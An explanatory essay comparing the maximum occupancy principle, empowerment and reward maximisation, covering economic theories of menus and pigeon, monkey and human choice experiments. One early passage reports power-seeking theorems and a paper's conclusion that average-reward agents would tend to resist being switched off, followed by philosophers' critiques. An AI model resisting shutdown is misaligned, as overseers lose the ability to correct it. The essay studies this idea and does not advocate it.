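For each reward function, V\*(s) is the return from state s under the best policy. The formula subtracts r(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

In the three-door example, suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent in the locked cell receives that cell's reward forever, so the cell's power is 1/2. An agent in the room can settle in whichever of the two cells has the higher reward, so the room's power is 2/3. The exit also has a power of 1/2, because Turner and colleagues assume that a terminal state keeps giving its own reward. If we assume instead that nothing follows death, and let rewards range from −1 to 1, the room's power is 1/3, while the locked cell and the exit both have a power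 of 0.

Their main theorems don't require the rewards to be random. They start from any reward function and cover all the ways of redistributing its rewards among the states. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 in one of four places (the exit, the locked cell or either cell of the room) and 0 everywhere else. The agent should choose the room in two of the four cases, and each of the other doors in one. In general, if one action opens up a copy of every future that another action does, plus some more, then at least as many redistributions favour the first action as favour the second. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, so every reward function that favours the locked cell is paired with one that favours the room.

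Turner and colleagues also prove that most reward functions favour staying alive in the video game Pac-Man if the agent cares about its average reward over the long run. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of others. This holds even when the reward has nothing to do with the game's score. The paper concludes that agents that care about long-run average reward would tend to resist being switched off if they could.

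Power also accounts for what happens along the way better than empowerment does. Suppose one traveller can take either of two roads, each leading to a different town. A second traveller can take either road and then choose either town. Both can end up in either of two towns, so each has an empowerment of 1 bit. But the second can combine the better road with the better town. If the value of each road and town is random between 0 and 1, the best trip is worth 1.33 on average to the second traveller and 1.23 to the first.

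Even so, the best action isn't always the one that gives the most power. Suppose a traveller wants to reach her favourite of three towns as soon as possible. One road goes to a distant junction from which she can reach all three, and another is a short cut to two of them. If power is the average value of the best town she can reach, the junction gives her 3/4 and the short cut 2/3. But the short cut leads to her favourite town two times out of three, so it is usually the better road. Turner and colleagues prove the general point with an example with the same numbers.

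They also acknowledge that an agent may not know how to use its options. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. They therefore suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows about. An agent that acts at random among five final states with random rewards has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 if it learns how to reach three of them, and to 5/6 if it learns how to reach all five.

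### How strong is the bias towards options?

In the three-door example, an agent with a randomly placed goal chooses the room half the time, whereas a MOP agent chooses it 99.6% of the time. So the fact that most goals favour keeping options open may not be enough to explain an agent that does so almost every time. But this bias grows with the number of options. If the room had 98 cells, 98% of randomly placed goals would be in it.

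In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examines Nick Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as survival, self-improvement and resources. Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that give them more choices later, leave less to chance and preserve their desires. But he finds no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, and he thinks these biases are at best weak support for Bostrom's fears about advanced AI.

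In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. A tonne of gold would help most people get what they want, but few people spend their lives looking for one because they would have to give up too much for a small chance of success. The power-seeking theorems also give equal weight to every redistribution of rewards, while people's goals, and the rewards that designers choose, aren't spread evenly over the possibilities.

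These results nevertheless explain why agents with ordinary goals often keep their options open, even if they don't value options in themselves. In these results, the value of options depends entirely on goals. For example, if the only possible goal is to be in the terminal state, that state gives the agent the most power.

### Ranking menus without preferences

If options are valuable in themselves, we should be able to compare menus without asking what anyone wants. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu tried to do this. They looked for a way to rank menus by how much freedom of choice they offer, and proposed three axioms:

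1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only way to rank menus that satisfies all three axioms is to count their options. By the first axiom, a menu with only a train offers as much freedom as a menu with only a blue car. If we add a bicycle to both, they stay equal by the third axiom. Repeating this step shows that any two menus of the same length offer the same freedom. It then follows from the second and third axioms that a longer menu always offers more freedom.

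Many economists found this result unacceptable. If we add a red car instead of a bicycle, a train and a red car should offer exactly as much freedom as a blue car and a red car, although the second pair hardly offers a choice. Amartya Sen objected that counting also treats three terrible options as equal to three excellent ones, and argued that we can't judge how much freedom people have without considering what they would want to choose. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a ranking that takes into account the preferences a reasonable person might have.

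Ranking menus by the number of dishes also satisfies Kreps's two conditions. If the diner has one mood for each dish, in which that dish is worth 1 to her and every other dish is worth 0, the total in Kreps's formula is the number of dishes on the menu. So we can't tell from her choice of menus alone whether she cares only about the number of dishes or has no idea which dish she will want.

MOP partly avoids Sen's objection. If several actions lead to equally valuable futures, a MOP agent values them only by how many there are, so redundant buttons pose much the same problem as the two cars. But the agent also considers where each action leads, so it doesn't accept the first axiom. It values a corridor whose only door opens onto the room more than one whose only door opens onto the locked cell. It would also avoid three kinds of rotten food if they would make it too ill to move. But it has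 no reason to prefer three delicious foods to three horrible-tasting ones that are equally nourishing.

### Food as a means to movement

Curiosity is usually thought to have evolved because it helped animals find rewards, and Kiefer describes MOP as an inversion of this picture. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues claim that the inversion removes the dilemma between exploring and exploiting. A reward maximiser that doesn't know its surroundings has to decide when to stop exploring and exploit the best food source it has found. A MOP agent eats to keep moving, so exploring doesn't compete with its goal, but it still has to decide how far it can safely wander before returning to eat.

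They also point out that few people would accept making money or eating as the sole goal of life, and that an excessive focus on either often indicates a psychological disorder. This is a good argument against a theory with one such goal, but most reward theories allow for several needs. An animal that has eaten and drunk enough may move on to another reward, such as company or play.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* argues that this reply leads to an infinite regress, which it calls the "homungoalus" problem. The name alludes to the homunculus, an imaginary little person in the head who would need another little person in his own head to explain how he thinks. The argument has four steps:

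1. A single fixed reward leads to repetitive behaviour, so to explain why animals do different things at different times, a reward theorist needs several rewards that take turns.
2. Something has to determine which reward is active at any given time.
3. If that is a higher reward, we need to explain what makes the higher reward active, and so on without end.
4. The regress stops only if there is one objective at the top that is always active.

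The authors place one objective at the top, which is to maximise path entropy or something similar. Below it are temporary drives such as thirst, and below those are goals, such as walking to one of two wells. Once the animal has drunk enough, the goal and the drive disappear, but the objective remains. Thirst signals that the animal is getting close to a terminal state, and the authors suggest that pain and fatigue may have evolved for similar reasons.

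The argument doesn't show that the top-level objective has to be path entropy. The authors themselves say it could be survival. It could also be a reward like the one Keramati and Gutkin propose, which depends on how far the body is from all its set points. When an animal is short of water, drinking becomes more rewarding, and no higher reward has to switch thirst on. There doesn't have to be a top-level objective at all. Hunger and thirst could inhibit each other, so that the stronger one controls what the animal does.

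A defender of MOP also has to explain why the agent wants its paths to be varied. If she replies that explanation has to stop somewhere, a reward theorist can likewise stop at the agent's desire for food.

### Where do rewards come from?

Natural selection could stop the regress without a higher goal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto treated reward functions as something that evolution can select. (Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*.) They defined a simulated animal's fitness separately from its reward, for example as the number of times it ate. They then tried many reward functions. Each animal spent its life learning to maximise its own reward, and the best reward function was the one whose animals had the highest average fitness.

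In one experiment, the animals lived in a small grid with two boxes that they could open to find food. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of every animal's life, so nothing an animal did in that time could raise its fitness. The best reward functions still rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Animals with these rewards practised on the empty boxes when young, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared.

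Someone who watched only the first half of such a life might conclude that the animal was playing, or that it liked to affect its surroundings. They would be right, since the animal found opening boxes rewarding in itself. But it had this reward only because opening boxes led to food later. So opening boxes is an end when we are explaining what the animal learns to do, and a means when we are explaining why it has that reward.

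The same could be true of a liking for open options. If the world changes unpredictably, animals that enjoy variety may leave more offspring than those that care only about food. They would value options for their own sake, although selection favoured this because options tend to be useful. A perfect planner would gain nothing from such a reward, since it could do just as well by aiming directly at fitness. Singh and colleagues' result therefore applies to animals with limited time to learn.

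This account is compatible with MOP as a theory of what animals want, but it weakens the claim that food must be only a means. Selection could equally have given animals direct desires for both food and variety, with neither desired for the sake of the other.

### Could changing tastes explain variety?

We can also derive a MOP agent's behaviour from ordinary rewards. To model people whose tastes vary from one occasion to the next, economists often use a method that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s and John Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. Suppose that at every step an agent has a whim about each available action, which is a random bonus for taking it. The agent knows its present whims before it chooses, but not its future ones.

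If the whims average 0 and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail of high values, then a state is worth on average

α ln Σₐ exp(vₐ/α)

Here vₐ is the discounted value of the future that follows action a, and α sets the size of the whims. This equation is the same as MOP's equation for the value of a state when β = 0, and the agent takes each action with the same probability as a MOP agent would. In the hallway, it goes to the room 99.6% of the time. It takes the exit only when its whim for the exit exceeds its whim for the room by more than 6.24.

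This agent is a reward maximiser whose state includes its current whims. Like Kreps's diner, it keeps its options open because it doesn't know what it will feel like doing later. To an observer who can't see the whims, it behaves exactly like a MOP agent. It even has the same problem with redundant buttons, because each extra button comes with its own whim.

A defender of MOP can reply that inventing a whim to explain each change of direction is like inventing a reward to fit any behaviour. This criticism is fair if there is no other evidence that the whims exist. But the two explanations predict different behaviour in some cases. Suppose an agent has just chosen to go left, and someone offers to send it right instead, where its future would be just as open. An agent with whims should resist, because it feels like going left. A MOP agent shouldn't mind which way it goes.

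### Paying for fewer options

People sometimes try to reduce their options. Some gamblers ask casinos to ban them, and some dieters refuse to keep biscuits in the house. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer devised a theory of such choices in 2001. They replaced Kreps's first condition with one that they called set betweenness. If one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined are no better than the first and no worse than the second. Together with conditions much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, this leads to the formula

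U(menu) = max over x of [ u(x) + v(x) ] − max over y of v(y)

Here u(x) is what an option is worth to the person when nothing tempts her, and v measures how tempting it is. If she chooses x, the effort of resisting is v for the most tempting option on the menu minus v(x).

Suppose salad is worth 4 to a dieter and isn't tempting, while cake is worth 1 and has a temptation of 2. A menu with only salad is worth 4, and a menu with only cake is worth 1. If the menu has both, she chooses salad, but having to resist the cake lowers the menu's value by 2, to 2. She would therefore give up as much as 2 to eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake. If the cake's temptation were 5, she would eat it, and the menu with both would be worth 1, the same as cake alone.

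Theories that make options the basic good have a serious difficulty with harmful options. Under MOP with β = 0, every extra action increases the value of a state, even an action that leads to death, because it adds a positive term to the sum of exponentials. The hallway is worth ln 513 to a MOP agent without the fatal door and ln 514 with it, so the agent is slightly better off with the door. It would never choose to lock that door, although many people would be glad to lock up a poison.

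Standard reward maximisers don't give up reward to remove options either, since they can leave them unused. But a reward theorist can explain the dieter by subtracting the effort of resisting temptation from her reward, as Gul and Pesendorfer in effect do. A defender of MOP can treat the temptation as part of the environment. Suppose an agent in the room has a twitch that pulls a fatal lever 1% of the time. At γ = 0.9, this reduces the value of the room from 6.93 to 6.36, so the agent would give up something to get rid of the lever. A gambler who expects to lose control may likewise see a ban as a way to protect his future options. This explanation is plausible for gambling and dangerous drugs, but much less so for a slice of cake.

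Another reason to give up options is to influence other people. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, pointed out that a general who burns the bridge behind his own army can show the enemy that his army won't retreat. If the enemy then withdraws, the army has lost one option and gained many others. Both kinds of theory can explain this, because the general gives up the bridge for what he expects to gain later.

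### What counts as an option?

To count someone's options, we have to decide where one option ends and the next begins. In 2024 the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued that people's values already influence how they divide up their options. In her main example, a woman called Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist who rejects the rules about separating meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might end up with a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values what she has explicitly rejected, because she still uses it to divide up her options.

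If Aronowitz is right, options can't be more basic than values, because what counts as an option depends partly on what a person values. Masha may see two options for lunch where a friend looking in the same fridge sees five. We could try to avoid this by counting every physically different movement as an option, but then moving a finger one millimetre further would be a new option, and to ignore such differences we would have to decide which ones matter.

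A reward theorist might reply that people divide up the world in whatever way best helps them get reward. A robot that walks through a hedge maze only needs to know the layout of the paths, whereas one that trims the hedges also needs to know their height. The designer can choose the divisions after choosing the reward, so the divisions reflect the reward. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents but denies that it is true of people, whose divisions also come from their language, their culture and their past. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press the key when someone changed direction, as we might expect from how the two languages use verbs of motion.

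Aronowitz's argument therefore also counts against the view that reward contains everything a person values. The argument is weakest where it moves from how people divide up possibilities to what they value. Masha's question about lunch may just be a habit, and she might drop it without regret if someone pointed it out. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiment that has looked for people's past values in the way they now divide up their options. She also restricts the argument to agents with limited capacities, because an ideal agent wouldn't have to simplify the world to plan.

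A change in what someone sees as their options can also give them some reason to adopt a new goal. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Zaid doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does. He gradually picks up his brother's way of seeing things, and when he makes plans, he begins to notice differences that matter to birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, because doing so would bring his explicit values into line with the way he now thinks.

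## Do animals and people value open options for their own sake?

An animal that goes where it has more options may simply expect to find more food there. To test whether animals or people value the options themselves, experimenters have to make sure that having a choice brings no extra food, money or useful information, and then see whether their subjects still prefer to have one. Psychologists have run such experiments on birds and people since the 1970s.

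### Birds that work for a choice

In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) let pigeons decide whether to have a choice. Each bird could peck at two white keys. Occasionally, a peck on one lit up two more keys, and a peck on the other lit up only one. In both cases the bird got food by pecking a lit key after a fixed time. The pigeons pecked more at the white key that led to two keys.

Pigeons may prefer two lit keys to one just because two are more interesting to look at. *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* (Catania and Sagvolden, 1980) removed this difference by lighting four keys each time. One entrance led to three green keys and a red one, and the other led to one green key and three red ones. Green keys gave food after a fixed time and red keys never did. Both arrangements had a three-to-one colour split, so their colour entropy was the same (0.81 bits). The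 birds consistently preferred the entrance that led to three green keys.

This result fits the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) better than it fits empowerment. All the green keys produce the same food, so if we count only whether the bird eats, it has 1 bit of control in both arrangements. But three green keys let it vary its pecks without missing a meal, which a MOP agent would value.

A reward theorist can explain the preference too. If a pigeon briefly prefers one of the four positions, that position has a green key three times out of four in the first arrangement but only once in four in the second. Catania and Sagvolden suggest that pigeons may learn that the key they currently prefer is more often available when they have a choice. They also suggest that natural selection may have favoured animals that prefer to choose.

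The preference for having a choice may not be very robust. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) tested 11 pigeons in a setting where every final choice led to food half the time. Three preferred to have a choice, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred not to have one. Two of the three that preferred a choice also strongly preferred one of the two key positions. A pigeon that likes to peck on the left can always do so when it has a choice, so it may want the left key rather than the choice itself.

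In *Choosing to Choose*, Goldsmith (2013) found that hens also preferred two keys to one. But the preference was weaker when she changed the timing so that the hens would enter both sides equally often, and a third experiment designed to strengthen it didn't restore it.

### Paying to stay in control

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), Leotti and Delgado showed people cues that signalled whether they were about to make a choice. People liked the cues that signalled a choice more than the cues that didn't. These cues also produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in motivation. *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* found a similar response in the nearby putamen. Because the striatum also processes ordinary rewards, its activity doesn't show whether people value the choice itself or expect it to bring them something.

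*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) measured how much money people would give up to choose for themselves. Its 50 participants repeatedly chose between two shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing, while in others the right shape lost nothing and the wrong one lost £10. The outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time. In the second part, participants could let a computer program choose for them, after seeing how often it was right and what it charged when it was. In a round with a possible gain, a program that was right 90% of the time and charged £2 would earn them about £7 on average, compared with £5 for guessing.

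The program was the better bet in half the rounds, but participants used it much less often than that:

| | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they used the program | 29% | 29% |
| Kept the choice when the program was better | 47% | 48% |
| Used the program when it was worse | 5% | 5% |
| Amount given up to keep the choice | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| The same, allowing for overconfidence | £2.50 | £3.53 |

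The last two rows show how much better the program had to be before participants used it half the time. Overconfidence explains only part of this reluctance, since on average they thought they were right 57% of the time. They also estimated fairly accurately how good their decisions about using the program had been, which suggests they knew they were losing money.

The real stakes were much smaller than these figures suggest. Participants' decisions cost them about 70p per round on average, but they received the average result of ten randomly selected rounds, so the expected cost of staying in control was also about 70p for the whole experiment. Someone might pay that much just to avoid the boredom of watching a program choose. Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, also finds that people value the right to decide for its own sake, but that how much they value it depends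 on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they stand to gain or lose. In an earlier quiz experiment described by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, people gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to bet on their own answers instead of a partner's.

Because the outcomes were random, participants who kept the choice had no control over what they won. They were paying either for the act of choosing or for control they wrongly thought they had.

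*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* tested whether people still want a choice when they could make a mistake. Suppose one option pays 80% of the time, and another lets people choose between a button that pays 80% of the time and one that pays 20%. Someone who takes the second option and presses the wrong button one time in ten will be paid only 74% of the time. People in the study preferred to choose even when the gap between the two buttons was larger. But how strongly they preferred it depended on the probability of reward, the risk and how much control they had, so it wasn't a fixed bonus for having options.

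### When actions make a difference

Two buttons that do the same thing offer a choice without offering any control. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, measures control by "instrumental divergence", which is how much the outcomes of the available actions differ. If T₁(o) and T₂(o) are the probabilities of outcome o after each of two actions, and T\*(o) is their average, then

ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log [ T₁(o)/T\*(o) ] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log [ T₂(o)/T\*(o) ]

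This equals the mutual information between action and outcome when the agent takes each action half the time. It is therefore closely related to one-step empowerment, which is the highest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can give.

Suppose one lever gives food 90% of the time and water 10% of the time, and a second lever does the reverse. Their divergence is 0.53 bits. If both levers instead give food or water with equal probability, the divergence is 0, although the outcomes are just as varied. Someone who is equally hungry and thirsty should expect the same reward from either pair. But after a large meal she will want water more than food, and the first pair lets her get water 90% of the time, while the second does so only half the time.

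Norton and Liljeholm scanned people's brains while they chose between gambling rooms, which differed in how much money they paid and how much the outcomes of the gambles diverged. In some rooms the players chose freely, while in others they had to alternate between the gambles, to test whether people simply liked a variety of outcomes. A model that treated divergence as a substitute for reward predicted the players' choices better than models based on money alone. Activity in two parts of the prefrontal cortex also tracked the values from this model.

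This evidence favours empowerment over MOP, whereas the pigeon experiment favoured MOP. A MOP agent that values only the variety of its own actions has no reason to prefer gambles with different outcomes, as long as it can act equally freely afterwards. However, Liljeholm explains the preference in terms of reward. People's tastes change, so they need divergence to get the most reward in the long run, and they may have come to value it for its own sake.

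### Could choice be a stand-in for reward?

People could also learn to like choosing. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, argue that the preference is a by-product of how the brain learns from reward. A learner of this kind keeps an estimate Q of what an option is worth and corrects it after each reward r:

change in Q = α(r − Q)

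The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, and α is the learning rate. Cockburn and colleagues propose that this error has more influence after an action the person chose freely.

Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If good and bad surprises influence a person's estimate of its value equally, the estimate settles around the correct value, 0.5. If good surprises count twice as much as bad ones after a free choice, it settles around 0.67. The person then prefers options she has chosen before to equally good options that someone assigned to her, even though she doesn't value choice as such. The difference in estimates disappears if the option always pays or never pays, because a learner with enough experience is then never surprised. A liking for choice as such should remain in both cases.

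This mechanism can't directly explain why Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants kept the choice, because each shape appeared only once, so it couldn't acquire an inflated value. But people may have learned outside the experiment that choosing tends to turn out well. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* proposes that good results from our own actions strengthen a general preference for choice, on top of any appeal that choice already has.

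Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that choosing for oneself has another benefit, because people learn more about how to get a reward again when they get it through their own action than when someone else arranges it for them. They also suggest that people may dislike delegating because they find its result more ambiguous than the result of choosing for themselves.

These explanations describe how reward could produce a preference for choice. But people may now value choosing for its own sake, just as the simulated animals came to find opening boxes rewarding in itself.

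### Keeping doors open

In 2004, Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely published four experiments with a computer game in which players clicked on doors to enter rooms, then clicked inside the rooms to earn small amounts of money. Changing rooms used up a click. In one version, a door shrank while the player was elsewhere and disappeared unless the player returned in time.

Players changed rooms more often when doors could disappear, and earned less as a result. They still did this when they knew what the rooms paid, when they had more practice and when the cost of changing rooms was more obvious.

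These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem that people value open options for their own sake. In the last one, players could get a door back after it had disappeared, so losing it did little to reduce their flexibility, but they still worked to keep the doors from disappearing. Shin and Ariely concluded that people are driven by a dislike of losing options rather than a desire for flexibility. A MOP agent would care much less about losing a door it could easily get back.

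### Exploring when nothing depends on it

The University of Iowa (2026) reports an experiment in which six pigeons could peck five buttons in any order. All 120 possible orders earned food. Over eight months and about 30,000 trials, every bird used all 120 orders. Each bird came to use some orders more than others, but none settled on a single order, and their favourites kept changing.

A reward maximiser has no reason to prefer one order over another, so this behaviour is consistent with reward maximisation but not predicted by it. A MOP agent would use all 120 orders equally often if they were equally easy and left it equally free to act afterwards. The pigeons' orders became less varied over time, which counts against this prediction unless some orders were easier than others. Simple reinforcement, which strengthens whatever the bird has just done, explains why some orders became more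 common, but it less easily explains why the favourites kept changing.

The variation could also be noise. If a pigeon sometimes forgets its habits or makes random errors, its favourites will drift even though it gains nothing from the change. Or the bird could be exploring. Even if the 30,000 trials are the total for all six birds, each bird tried each order about 40 times on average, so it had little left to learn about the buttons as they were. But it couldn't know that the rules would stay the same. Edward Wasserman, who led the research, suggests that keeping some variability may be useful because the world could change.

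*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a review by Moreno-Bote and colleagues, gives three examples of animals that seem to explore or seek information without being rewarded for it. The first example it gives is that rats prefer exploring mazes to staying in a cage with free food, but the study it cites is about mice. In 2021, Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues let 20 mice move freely between a cage and a branching maze with 64 dead ends. Half of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one of the dead ends. The other half had no reward in the maze but also explored it extensively.

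An animal in a new place may be looking for food, water or an escape route, even if it needs none of them yet. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that simple rules about which way to turn next explained most of the mice's exploration of the maze, and these rules didn't require a mouse to remember everywhere it had been. The mice may therefore have covered the maze efficiently without representing how many future paths were open to them.

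The second example is that monkeys will give up rewards for information that has no reward attached. The paper cited for this is about how patient monkeys are when they forage. A different study, by Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin (2015), provides better evidence. They found that monkeys gave up some water to find out early how a gamble had turned out. The information couldn't change the outcome, so a monkey that wanted only water should not have given any up. But the information didn't give the monkey any more options either, and it was about a reward.

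The third example is that zebrafish keep moving even though prey is nearby and every location is similarly rewarding. The 2020 study behind this claim modelled how young zebrafish choose their movements, and found that hungry fish moved in ways that helped them find food, while well-fed fish favoured safety. Hunger therefore partly explains their movements, although a MOP agent would also look for food when its energy was low.

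The review also cites a finding that children choose harder games when they play for fun than when they are trying to win. This is hard to explain if children only want to succeed, but they may also enjoy the challenge or want to learn.

### Empowerment in a video game

The largest study of empowerment in people used records from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game. Players start with four elements and combine them to make as many as 720 objects, such as mud from earth and water. In 2023, Franziska Brändle and colleagues compared explanations of which combinations players tried. A player who wanted immediate success would choose the combinations most likely to make something, while one who sought empowerment would also try to make objects usable in many further combinations.

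The players' choices showed both tendencies. The preference for empowering objects disappeared in a version of the game that replaced the familiar objects with meaningless ones. Players had apparently used their knowledge of the world to guess which objects would be useful later.

"Empowerment" here means the number of new objects that an object makes possible, not the channel capacity defined earlier. Reward can also naturally explain the result, because the point of the game is to discover new objects, and a player who wants to discover as many as possible should first make the ones that lead to others. The study shows that people plan for future options in a large and fairly natural setting, but not that they want those options for their own sake.

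### What dopamine neurons respond to

The best-known neural evidence for reward learning comes from dopamine neurons. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the neurons responded to the signal instead, and their activity fell if the juice did not arrive. We would expect this pattern from a reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. If a monkey expects 0.5 units of juice, receiving 1 unit gives an error of +0.5 and receiving none gives −0.5.

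This supports the mechanistic claim that something in the brain represents reward and guides learning, but it doesn't show whether the monkey values juice as an end or as a means. Juechems and Summerfield note that researchers usually stop an experiment when the monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work. The monkeys therefore need the juice, and an unexpected drop of it helps them whether their goal is to get juice, keep their bodies in balance or stay able to act.

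Dopamine neurons also respond to things other than food and drink. In monkeys, they respond to a cue that gives advance information about a reward much as they do to juice. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* also describes an experiment on mice that moved around an open arena with nothing to gain. When a brief burst of dopamine coincided with a movement such as rearing or running, the mouse was then more likely to repeat that movement, and the sequence of movements that followed became more varied.

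The review suggests that the dopamine may signal how surprising the mouse's next action is, which would make it like the amount a MOP agent earns for an unlikely action. But the bursts coincided with the movements at random, and may have reinforced whatever the mouse was doing, as an unexpected drop of juice would. To support MOP, the bursts would have to be larger before actions the mouse rarely takes.

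### When people want fewer options

In an experiment from 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered shoppers either 24 or 6 kinds of jam to taste at a stall in a shop. More shoppers stopped when there were 24 kinds, but only 3% of them bought any, compared with 30% of those who stopped when there were 6. The larger selection seems to have made it harder for people to decide.

Later studies often failed to find this effect, which psychologists call choice overload. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In a second meta-analysis in 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues concluded that having more options causes problems when the options are complex, the decision is difficult or people are unsure what they want. So people don't generally dislike having many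 options, but adding options doesn't always make them better off. Both a reward theorist and a defender of MOP can treat the effort of comparing options as a drawback.

Commitment devices, which people use to restrict their own future choices, are stronger evidence against a general desire for open options. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin studied a bank in the Philippines that offered some of its customers a savings account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or savings goal of their choice. 28% of these customers accepted, giving up the option to withdraw earlier even though the account paid no more interest than an ordinary one. Like the gamblers who ask casinos to ban them, they may have been protecting larger options, such as being able to pay for school later. Most customers turned the account down, so the study also suggests that people vary in how much they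 want to restrict themselves.

### Has anyone tested MOP directly?

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* lists how to decide between theories of intrinsic motivation as an open question. It doesn't describe any experiment in which researchers fitted both MOP and a reward model to the same animals or people and compared the models' predictions.

*Evidence for entropy maximisation in human free choice behaviour* (Rens et al., 2023) comes fairly close to testing whether people value open options for their own sake. Participants moved through a virtual building to reach rewards. One room let them choose between two doors, while another let them use only one. A model that included both money and the availability of options predicted where people went better than a model based on expected money alone. In a second study, people preferred a room with four doors to one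 with three.

This is evidence that available options, as well as money, affect people's choices. But the better model still includes reward as a separate goal, whereas MOP treats reward only as a means. A reward theorist can also explain the result by adding a fixed bonus for entering the room with more doors. MOP predicts more specifically that the preference for the extra door should be weaker in the second study, if the doors are otherwise equally good. This is because the entropy of an even choice rises by 0.69 from one door to two, but by only 0.29 from three to four.
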